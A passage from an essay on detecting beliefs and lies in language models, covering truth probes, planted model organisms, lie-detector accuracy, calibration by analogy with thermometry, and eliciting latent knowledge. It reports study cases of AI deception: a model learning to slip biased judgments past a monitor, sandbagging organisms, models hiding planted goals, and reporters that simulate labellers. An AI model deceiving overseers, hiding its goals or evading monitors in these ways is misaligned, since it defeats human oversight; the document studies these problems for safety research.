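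David Lewis started instead with an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Chalmers points out that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, while Lewis's can also look inside. Interpretability researchers are closer to Lewis's interpreter. Lewis also understood charity differently. His interpreter attributes to Karl the mistakes that we would have made with Karl's evidence and training, which resembles the standard of reasonableness that Herrmann and Levinstein rejected.

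Whether charity makes a check circular depends on what the researcher concludes from the check. If she chose a direction because it agreed with a list of facts, that agreement is not evidence that the model's beliefs are true.

The assumption that the model is right is much less of a problem if it covers only a starting set of questions, as it does for Herrmann and Levinstein. They compare this set to the questions one would first ask a speaker of an unknown language, such as whether there are chairs in the room. They hope to establish a method on true beliefs first and then use it to find systematically false ones.

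A researcher can use this to test an interpretation based on charity. She fits a probe on simple facts, stops adjusting it, and then looks for mistakes that the model makes consistently, which Chalmers takes to suggest a false belief. Suppose the model says in ten different phrasings that Reno is east of San Diego, and also plans a road trip on that basis. A probe that reads the model's beliefs should score "Reno is west of San Diego" as false, even though it is true. If the probe scores it as true, it is tracking the facts, or something that goes with them, rather than the model's belief.

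This test can correct the original assumption, so the reasoning isn't viciously circular. But it also assumes that the model's answers about Reno are sincere. That is reasonable when the model has no apparent reason to lie, but a lie detector has to work when the model does have such a reason.

### Probes that follow the model's preferred answer

A recent set of experiments separated what is correct from what the model prefers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, start from the fact that a model can reach the same answer in many ways, such as through different solutions to a maths problem. They call all the texts that end in a given answer its answer basin. The basin's mass is the total probability that the model gives to those texts:

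m(a) = Σ P(y), summed over every text y that gives the answer a.

They estimate this by sampling many solutions or, for multiple-choice questions, by using the probabilities of the option letters. Since a model may favour the letter A regardless of the answer beside it, they present the options in different orders and average the results.

They propose that many probes for correctness, safety or social bias actually follow these masses. Their main experiments used two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma 3 models. To separate the two explanations, they trained probes on pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and always labelled the right answer as positive. The model assigned much more probability to the right answer in the aligned condition and to the wrong answer in the conflict condition.

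Both kinds of probe then chose answers to the same new questions. The baseline ranked answers by the average log-probability of their words. On three benchmarks covering science questions, social bias and safety, the aligned probes beat this baseline with all four models, and the conflict probes always fell below it. The labels were equally correct in both conditions, so the difference came from the model's preferences in the training pairs.

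Yu and colleagues describe this as a reversal, but a probe can fall below the baseline without systematically picking wrong answers. The baseline was 50% to 65% accurate on the science questions, depending on the model, while guessing gives 25%. The effect was also milder when a smaller Qwen model trained to follow instructions was tested on school maths problems. The probe's accuracy there was 78.7% after aligned training and 70.7% after conflict training.

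In another experiment, the team removed all correct answers from the training data. For each training question, they took the most and least probable wrong answers and trained the probe to score the more probable one higher. The table shows how these probes did on new science questions.

| Model | Pairs ranked in order of the model's probabilities | Correct answer chosen | Correct answer chosen by baseline |
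|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 80% | 78% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 82% | 81% | 56% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 83% | 83% | 65% |

A probe trained without correctness labels can look like a good probe for correctness because it learns which answers the model chooses, and the model usually chooses the right one. The probes' lead over the baseline is less impressive than it looks, because their training labels came from the model's choices among listed options, while the baseline scores each answer without showing the model the others. Beating the baseline doesn't show that the probes capture more than the model's own choices reveal.

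The team also tested interventions on the smaller Gemma model. They built a vector by averaging the difference between right and wrong answers on questions where the model already preferred the right one. Adding this vector helped the model's preferred answer more than the other, even when the preferred answer was wrong. Because the preferred answer was always right in those original questions, the vector could have captured either correctness or preference, and its effects suggest that it captured preference.

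### A rival to belief, or a form of it?

The results are roughly what one would expect if the probes detected belief, although Yu and colleagues present their account as an alternative to the view that these directions represent concepts such as correctness. The model gets the conflict questions wrong. If its preferred answer is what it believes, the labels in that condition mark answers it disbelieves as positive and answers it believes as negative, so a probe that detects belief would have to reverse its sign to fit them.

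*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring a model's degree of belief from its next-token probabilities. On that view, the experiments support calling the direction "what the model takes to be correct", but count against calling it "correct".

However, Hofweber and colleagues also argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas an internal state whose purpose is to predict text can work properly even if it represents the world inaccurately. They think further training can change this if it rewards truthful answers. The four models in the main experiments had only the initial training on text, so by this argument their answer probabilities may just be predictions of what people write.

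Herrmann and Levinstein argue that we can't infer how a system does something from what it is trained to do. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but they still track the truth in some areas because doing so is useful. I find this more persuasive as a reply to the claim that models trained for other goals can't track the truth than as evidence that they do.

Lie detection requires distinguishing what a model believes from the output it prefers. A lying model gives high probability to an answer it takes to be false, so a probe that tracks answer probabilities would score the lie as true.

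A researcher could test whether a probe tracks a model's beliefs or its planned output by asking the same questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to answer wrongly. If the probe's scores shift to match the wrong answers, the probe is tracking the planned output. If they still match the original answers, that is better evidence that it tracks belief. But the test assumes that the instruction doesn't change the model's beliefs, which can be wrong.

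### Deception without reliable labels

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A test needs clear cases of both strategic deception and honesty, and labelling them requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

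Some behaviour misleads people without being strategic. A stick insect looks like a twig whatever it does. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. We can tell the last two cases apart by changing what the other party believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, its behaviour is probably a learned habit.

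The same question arises for a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have planned this or acquired a habit. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say that finding out would take further investigation.

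### Playing a part

Role play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret agent guarding documents, and the President asks whether they are safe after a security incident. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as though writing a story. MASK would count the reply as dishonest. But an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to her readers, and the model may have been doing something similar.

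Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. All except Gemma rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than a comparison set of real user prompts. When asked who would probably write such a prompt, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. These questions may have raised a suspicion that was absent when the models answered the original prompts, so the evidence is only suggestive.

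In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. A model that knows the right answer but gives a wrong one seems to be deceiving the user. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter and then often explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a deceiver wouldn't normally reveal. It may have been trying to refuse while still following the instruction to give a letter, or it may have been trying to deceive and done so badly. The dataset's creators have since changed the prompts.

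### When a prompt changes the belief

Researchers often establish what a model believes in one conversation and then label a contradictory statement in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues tested this method by telling Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Under this method, Gemini's later claim to be Qwen counts as a lie, because it says it is Gemini in other conversations. But the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim without strong contrary evidence or prompts designed to make it break its instructions. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed the model's belief, which would make the statement honest.

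A model that was lying would also stick to its story, so persistence alone doesn't show that a model believes what it says. The comparisons are more helpful. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, and neither did giving it a much less plausible character. After the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again when asked to stop role-playing.

If the labels in a benchmark are wrong in this way, a detector's high score means little. Suppose the model plays a character in every "deceptive" example and in none of the "honest" ones. A probe for role play would get a perfect score, but it wouldn't show whether a model out of character is telling the truth.

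### Possible workarounds

Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these problems, and think that most are useful but none is enough.

- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but labelling them still requires knowing the model's beliefs and deciding whether fiction counts.
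- They could use the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A written plan to deceive is usually clear evidence. But if they label everything else as honest, they mislabel any deception that the model didn't write down, and a detector may learn only to recognise the written plan.
- They could train a model to hold a chosen belief, although they would then have to check that it really holds it (the next section describes attempts to do this).
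- They could study models carrying out complicated tasks in realistic settings. Actions give more evidence about beliefs than conversation does, but there are also more possible explanations for each action.
- They could train a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on strategic deception. It might, but without clear examples nobody could demonstrate this, and companies would have little reason to act on a costly warning.

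Even with plenty of data, it can be hard to tell what a language model believes. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. A system's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so if we know two of the three, we can often infer the third. We can safely assume that a dog wants food, so its actions show where it thinks the food is. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and in a conversation its only actions are further statements. When two statements conflict, it is hard to say which one expresses the belief. Other kinds of action give much better evidence. If an agent tells a user that a file is worthless and then makes three backups of it, the backups suggest that it believes the file has value.

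On this view, a model could also have beliefs that no probe could find. A chess program may regularly play a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding good moves of that kind, even though no internal state represents the attack. A pattern of deception could arise in a similar way. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that, on many theories, belief may not require an internal representation, but they think a readable representation would be far more useful to people trying to understand a model.

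A person or a model may sometimes have no definite belief. Someone who has left her keycard at home, for example, may have no specific belief about whether it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or in a drawer. Chalmers discusses models whose answer to a question changes with the wording, and compares them to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person neither clearly believes something nor clearly doesn't. Neither "lie" nor "honest" correctly labels an answer to such a question, so researchers should leave the question out of the test set.

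## Trying the method on models with a known answer

Researchers who lack good examples of a belief or a lie can try to make some. They plant a concept, a goal or a false belief in a network, run a method on it, and count how often the method finds what they planted. They also run the method on networks in which they planted nothing, to count false alarms. Laboratories that test water for lead calibrate their instruments in the same way, by first trying them on samples with a known amount of added lead and on samples without any.

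### What the error rates mean

Suppose a detector finds 90% of planted concepts and wrongly reports 10% of absent ones. A researcher runs it on 1,000 candidate concepts in an unfamiliar model, 100 of which are real. The detector reports 90 of the 100 real concepts and 90 of the 900 absent ones, so only half of its reports are correct.

| Real concepts among 1,000 candidates | Real ones reported | Absent ones reported | Chance that a report is right | Chance that an unreported candidate is real |
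|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |

Researchers can use planted cases to estimate the two error rates, but not the share of candidates that are real, which nobody knows for most concepts in a language model.

The error rates measured on planted concepts must also hold for natural ones. This is more likely if the planted concepts are about as strong as natural ones, the network stores them in the same way, and it has as many other concepts alongside them. The absent cases must also be realistic, since a "capital city" detector that raises few false alarms on random cities may raise many on famous ones. If planted concepts were unusually strong and the hit rate on natural ones was only 45%, the detector would report 45 real concepts along with the 90 absent ones, so only a third of its reports would be right.

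### A microprocessor as a test case

Neuroscientists rarely know the right answer about a brain, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried their field's methods on the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and other early computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulation shows the state of all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording studied the chip's behaviour as it started up three video games.

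Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, much as researchers study the effects of brain damage. Disabling each of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling each of another 1,560 stopped all three games, but disabling some of the others stopped only one game. Those transistors belong to simple components, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

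Other transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five shown in the paper directly helped set that brightness. Another method summarised all the activity in six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The matches were correct, but they revealed little about how the chip computes.

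Jonas and Kording accept that a chip differs from a brain in many ways, and a chip that repeated a single operation might have given clearer results. Even so, anyone who knows the chip's wiring can immediately see that the "Donkey Kong transistor" is a mistake, which repeating the experiment on the same three games would not reveal.

### Programs compiled into weights

The nearest equivalent among neural networks is a transformer built without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights. One of the paper's programs reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the string "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

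The compiled network first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The activation has 14 numbers, of which 12 encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Before the attention head runs, the activation at a position contains nothing about earlier letters, so a probe that seems to find the fraction there must be using something correlated with it in the test strings. The researcher can also measure the false-alarm rate by searching for quantities that the program is known not to compute.

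The compiled networks that provide this certainty are less realistic than trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions. A method could do well on compiled networks only because of this simpler structure. Lindner and colleagues made theirs more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in overlapping directions, but most of their structure still came from the compiler.

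### Networks trained to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, gave up some certainty to get more natural weights. They wanted networks with a known circuit, the set of parts that carries out a computation. They assigned each step of a program to a part of a new network, then trained the network on interchange interventions, so that swapping a part's state between two runs would change the output in the same way as swapping the matching step's value in the program.

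An earlier version of this training never intervened on parts without an assigned step, so those parts could contribute to the output undetected. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped the states of those parts too, and penalised any change in the output. They trained the main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result in every validation case. The resulting weights were much more like those of ordinary trained networks than the weights of compiled networks are.

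The team compared five methods of finding circuits on 16 of the collection's 86 networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the network to mask. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits worked out by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

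The ranking may partly reflect how the team made the networks. Subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the network. The gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because the team trained them to perfect scores. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks won't give faithful results on large ones. That is a reasonable presumption, but a method that failed only because of small gradients might do better on a network trained in the usual way.

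The answer key is also slightly uncertain. When the team replaced a part's activation with its average, only parts inside the intended circuit affected the output, but when they set it to zero, parts outside the circuit did too. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. With a compiled network, anyone can settle whether the circuit is correct by reading the program.

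### Features planted in synthetic data

Researchers can test sparse autoencoders without a network by building artificial activations from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once.

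When all the planted features were equally common, three of the designs found almost none of them, although their reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations. One of the three recovered only 3 features, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information to find the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were far rarer than others. Reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation with every design, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. On a real language model, a researcher could measure how much variation the reconstructions accounted for, but not what share of the features had been recovered. A concept that matters for safety may well be rare, and therefore among the most likely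 to be missing.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, but kept some of the autoencoders' weights at or near their random starting values. Descriptions of these autoencoders' features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and other standard scores were just as close. These scores therefore aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has learned the model's own features.

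Planted features can test the benchmarks too. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) includes a count of the different planted features an autoencoder has matched, so finding the same one repeatedly doesn't count as success. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 planted features, some of them subtypes of others, to check whether autoencoders with better benchmark scores also recover the planted features better.

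Controlling the data gives less certainty when a network learns from it freely. Nicolson and colleagues chose which of their coloured shapes were striped triangles, but they couldn't control whether the network would use the colour red as a clue.

### Planting goals and beliefs in language models

Researchers can't write a large language model's weights by hand, so they have to train a property into it and then check that the training worked. They call a model trained this way to test methods for finding the property a model organism. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden goal or behaviour in a model, and another team, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it.

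Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 such models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, and doesn't disclose it when asked. The team also built an automated investigator, whose success depended heavily on how they had planted the behaviour. Models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and stronger training against disclosure made auditing harder still. Because the success rate varies even among planted behaviours, no single rate can be applied to natural ones.

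Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. The differences in activations revealed what the extra training had been about, even when the models were processing unrelated text. The paper calls these traces artificially strong and recommends mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) says that an organism should remain as capable as the model it stands in for, and that earlier studies often didn't report whether theirs did.

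Beliefs are harder to plant than behaviours, because a model can repeat a claim without relying on it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

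The team then gave the model related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and had another model argue with it over four turns. They also checked whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true statements. Plausible claims often passed all three tests. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

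Claims that appeared only in the prompt affected related tasks, but models often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that training could strengthen such beliefs, though not enough to withstand repeated push-back.

These models could be a good test for truth probes, because the planted beliefs are false and the researcher knows what they are. But the test becomes circular if she keeps only the models whose activations for the planted claim resemble those for true statements, since a truth probe is then very likely to succeed. To avoid this, she can choose the models by their behaviour and apply the probe afterwards.

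She should also repeat the checks after any further training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes models trained to please a particular authority and then trained on documents that planted new beliefs. They still favoured that authority afterwards, but slightly less often.

### Checking that a model organism is lying

A model organism can make a false claim without lying, since it may believe the claim or repeat it out of habit. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

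Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute built 13 new model organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One type believes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly at maths questions in English. To make them, the team wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour, collected the model's reasoning and answers under those instructions, and had another model edit that reasoning and those answers. They then trained the original model on the edited texts without the instructions.

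The team checked for the hidden belief mainly through the organisms' written reasoning, discarding any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. But the organisms had learned from examples of such reasoning, so they might have been repeating it without holding the belief. For the gender and maths organisms, the team therefore wrote new questions on which the belief would matter without being mentioned.

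One task was to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. A model with no view about the user would probably choose the masculine form, so a feminine form is evidence that the model believes the user is a woman. On questions like this, the organisms acted on the planted gender 60% of the time with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new maths questions. The four other types of organism didn't have this extra check, so the evidence for their beliefs is weaker.

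### How the lie detectors did

Cooney and colleagues first tested four detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. All four detectors tended to do better on models that scored higher on a general capability index, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71.

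Part of this trend may come from a change in the type of model. One detector is a language model that reads the tested model's reasoning and answer and judges whether it lied. Its balanced accuracy was 0.98 on several of the most capable models but 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't normally write out its reasoning first. Model size alone also predicted detection accuracy poorly. A probe trained on the model's replies to the question "did you lie?" scored 0.68 on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and 0.82 on a much smaller version.

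The results were much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives medians for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
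| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the answer itself still tended to rank lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but its balanced accuracy was close to guessing. The team had set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and the organisms' lies and honest answers probably fell mostly on the same side of it. A probe's ranking can therefore carry over to new cases even if its threshold doesn't.

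To find out whether the training was responsible, the team also prompted an ordinary Qwen model to behave like the gender organisms. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so the training probably caused its drop on the trained versions. The other two detectors in the table scored close to chance even on the prompted model, so they had trouble with this kind of lie whether it came from training or prompting.

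The judge that reads the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms. Cooney and colleagues warn that this score is partly an artefact, because they kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. This selection favours any detector that reads the reasoning, and a model whose reasoning did not reveal its beliefs would be a much harder test.

### From detector scores to a claim about a model

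Cooney and colleagues describe what it would take to claim, for example, that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. Their argument starts from the detector's miss rate on planted lies and adds several assumptions. The planted lies must really be lies. The model must not make its lies easier to catch during the test than in use. The team that builds the test models must make their lies at least as hard to detect as the training of real models could.

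They don't think anyone can yet support these assumptions with high confidence, and even if someone could, the measured scores would be too low. Suppose the chance of a hidden goal is 10% before the test. If the detector from the worked example flags nothing, the chance falls to 1.2%. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 flags lies and honest answers equally often, so the chance stays at 10% when it flags nothing. A score of 0.65 could mean that a detector catches 35% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. If that detector flags nothing, the chance falls only to about 7%.

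The paper therefore concludes that current methods can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs. It adds that the detectors may still be useful in a broader audit, where a moderate signal can help and it matters less whether that signal tracks lying or general misbehaviour.

### The experimenter's regress

Cooney and colleagues point out that showing an organism believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection. To test a lie detector, a researcher needs verified lies, but verifying them requires a detector that already works.

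The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem in *Changing Order* (1985) and called it the experimenter's regress. His main example was the search for gravitational waves. From 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large metal bars were picking them up, but other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Physicists needed to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth to decide whose detector worked, but they needed a working detector to find that out.

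Weber's critics calibrated the bars by feeding artificial pulses into them, and their method of analysis found these pulses better than his did. Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape. Collins concluded that calibration settles a dispute only among people who already agree that the artificial signal resembles the real one. The philosopher Allan Franklin objected that physicists had other good reasons to reject Weber's results, including an error in one of his computer programs. Similarly, the value of planted lies depends on how closely they resemble natural lies.

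### How thermometers escaped the problem

Early users of mercury thermometers assumed that mercury expands evenly as it warms, but testing this seems to require already knowing the temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists still arrived at a reliable standard. They began with crude instruments that could show which of two things was warmer but gave no numbers. They used these to look for fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. The temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel and the air dissolved in the water, so they used the steam above it, which was steadier.

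In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other. If two give different readings in the same bath, at least one must be wrong, whatever the true temperature is. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature without referring to any particular substance, and physicists used his definition to correct the air thermometer. Each stage relied on the previous one and corrected it.

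### Does the comparison hold for concepts?

Researchers know what a compiled network computes without using an interpretability method, because its weights were written from a program. But success on a compiled network doesn't calibrate a probe for a language model. A thermometer calibrated in melting ice can then measure a bath of unknown temperature, whereas researchers have to fit a new probe for every network. In a language model, the best substitute for a known program may be a set of simple facts that the model states, acts on and defends when challenged.

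Researchers can copy Regnault's comparison more directly, and several current methods would fail it. Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders shared fewer than half of their features, and Noël's prompts produced model rankings that barely agreed. Such disagreement reveals a problem even when nobody knows the right answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two probes trained on the same reviews can both respond to opinions of the food.

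Some of this work has corrected earlier work. After linear probes failed with the labels "black" and "white", the Othello researchers replaced them with "mine" and "yours". Earlier work on a gender model organism had tested whether the model's belief affected new answers, but when Cooney and colleagues asked their own questions, the version trained to assume a woman still assumed a man 23% of the time.

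A sceptic can reply that thermometry succeeded because temperature is a single quantity that laws connect to many others. It affects when ice melts, how gases expand and how efficiently an engine can run, so a bad scale would have caused errors in several areas. No comparable laws connect a model's belief that it has a secret goal to other things researchers can measure. Training can also teach a model to evade a detector, a problem thermometry didn't have. If researchers developed all their methods on planted cases, agreement between those methods may show only that they all detect signs of planting.

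This reply is much stronger for hidden beliefs than for facts such as the state of a game board, which a program can compute and an intervention can change. Researchers could plant the same belief in several ways and always verify it with methods other than the one being tested. But Cooney and colleagues suspect that a belief several methods can detect may also be easier for the method being tested to detect. The hit rate would then apply at best to beliefs that some known method can already reveal. Nobody can make a verified example of a belief that no method can reveal, so calibration can't supply a hit rate for such beliefs.

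## Concepts that reach beyond settled human facts

Researchers who plant a belief in a model know what they are looking for, but nobody knows the answers to many of the questions people would like to ask an AI system. Sometimes people have the concept but can't tell whether it applies, as when a doctored video keeps them from knowing whether a diamond is still in its vault. In other cases they lack the concept, as when a chess program uses a kind of plan that no player has a name for.

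### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video can show the diamond on its pedestal either because the actions keep thieves out or because they put a picture in front of the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after such tampering, its activations presumably contain information about the tampering.

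To get at that information, researchers could train a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to label with certainty. But two quite different reporters would get all of these cases right. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and turns it into a yes or no. A human simulator works out what a person would say after watching the predicted video.

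| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | a diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it openly | an empty pedestal | no | no | yes |
| A thief rigs the camera clumsily | a diamond and the edge of a photograph | no | no | yes |
| A thief rigs the camera perfectly | a diamond | no | yes | no |

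Testing a reporter on ten thousand labelled cases is circular as evidence that it translates the predictor's state, because a direct translator and a human simulator would both pass. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If someone labels a perfect theft "yes", the human simulator fits the training data better than the direct translator does.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. For a capable enough system with enough information, honest answers are also truthful, so rewarding true answers could train honesty, but not if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, because every system that performs optimally will then simulate the evaluator. Even if the evaluator would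 make mistakes only outside training, training may still produce a simulator.

This second result assumes that training doesn't favour any one of the systems that perform equally well. Real training probably does favour some, and the theorem doesn't establish how often it would produce a simulator. The result also covers only training that depends on the system's behaviour, so it leaves open whether examining the system's internals could help. Friedl and colleagues further assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which is doubtful.

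### Green and grue

Philosophy has an older version of this problem. In 1955 Nelson Goodman defined an object as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

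Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on the language one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". In his view, we prefer "green" because people have long used it to make successful predictions.

The human simulator works much like grue, with "cases people can check" in place of "before the date". Its answers track whether the diamond is there in the cases people can check, and whether it appears to be there in the rest. It is a more serious rival than grue because people predict what others will say all the time, while nobody uses "grue" in ordinary life. "What the labeller would say" also accurately describes where the labels came from, so Goodman's reason for preferring "green" doesn't favour the direct translator.

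### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Because the labelled cases can't distinguish the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues consider penalising internal features that only a human simulator should have. They test each idea by looking for a possible world in which it fails.

One idea is to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. But if the predictor represents the world atom by atom, the dictionary's entry for "diamond" may be extremely long. The dictionary can keep growing as predictors become more sophisticated, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

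Penalising computation has a similar weakness. A direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, but if the predictor has ten trillion variables, even looking up the answer to a simple question may take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty, because training might include problems that would take too much computation for a simulated human to solve.

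A third penalty relies on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor generates the video last, so a reporter that needs the video is suspect. In the counterexample, a thief rigs the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. By the time the thief decides, the rigged camera has already determined what people will believe. A reporter penalized for using later steps of the computation could therefore learn to report what people will believe instead of what is true.

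Researchers could also compare answers across similar cases. If tampering is visible in one video and invisible in an almost identical one, a human simulator reports it only in the first. But a reporter could also learn to make its false answers consistent.

These counterexamples show that the penalties aren't guaranteed to work, but the penalties could still work on an ordinary network. That is a much weaker requirement, and researchers can test it.

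Interventions have a related problem. If a researcher knew which activations represent a theft, she could swap them into a run without a theft while keeping the predicted video the same. This should change a direct translator's answer but not a human simulator's. However, she would have to find those activations using thefts that people could see, so they might represent only visible thefts.

A researcher can improve the test by hiding a second camera from the labellers and staging thefts that only this camera records. A reporter that detects these thefts isn't simulating the labellers. It could still be simulating someone who has seen both recordings, so the test extends what researchers can check but doesn't remove the limit.

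### Extending the labels without end

One argument against a guaranteed solution starts by supposing that somebody has found one. Take a question that has a definite answer in every case under consideration, and an easy set of cases that people can recognise and label perfectly. The imagined method has two guarantees. It always produces a reporter that never says "yes" when the truth is "no", and that correctly says "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set. The argument then goes as follows:

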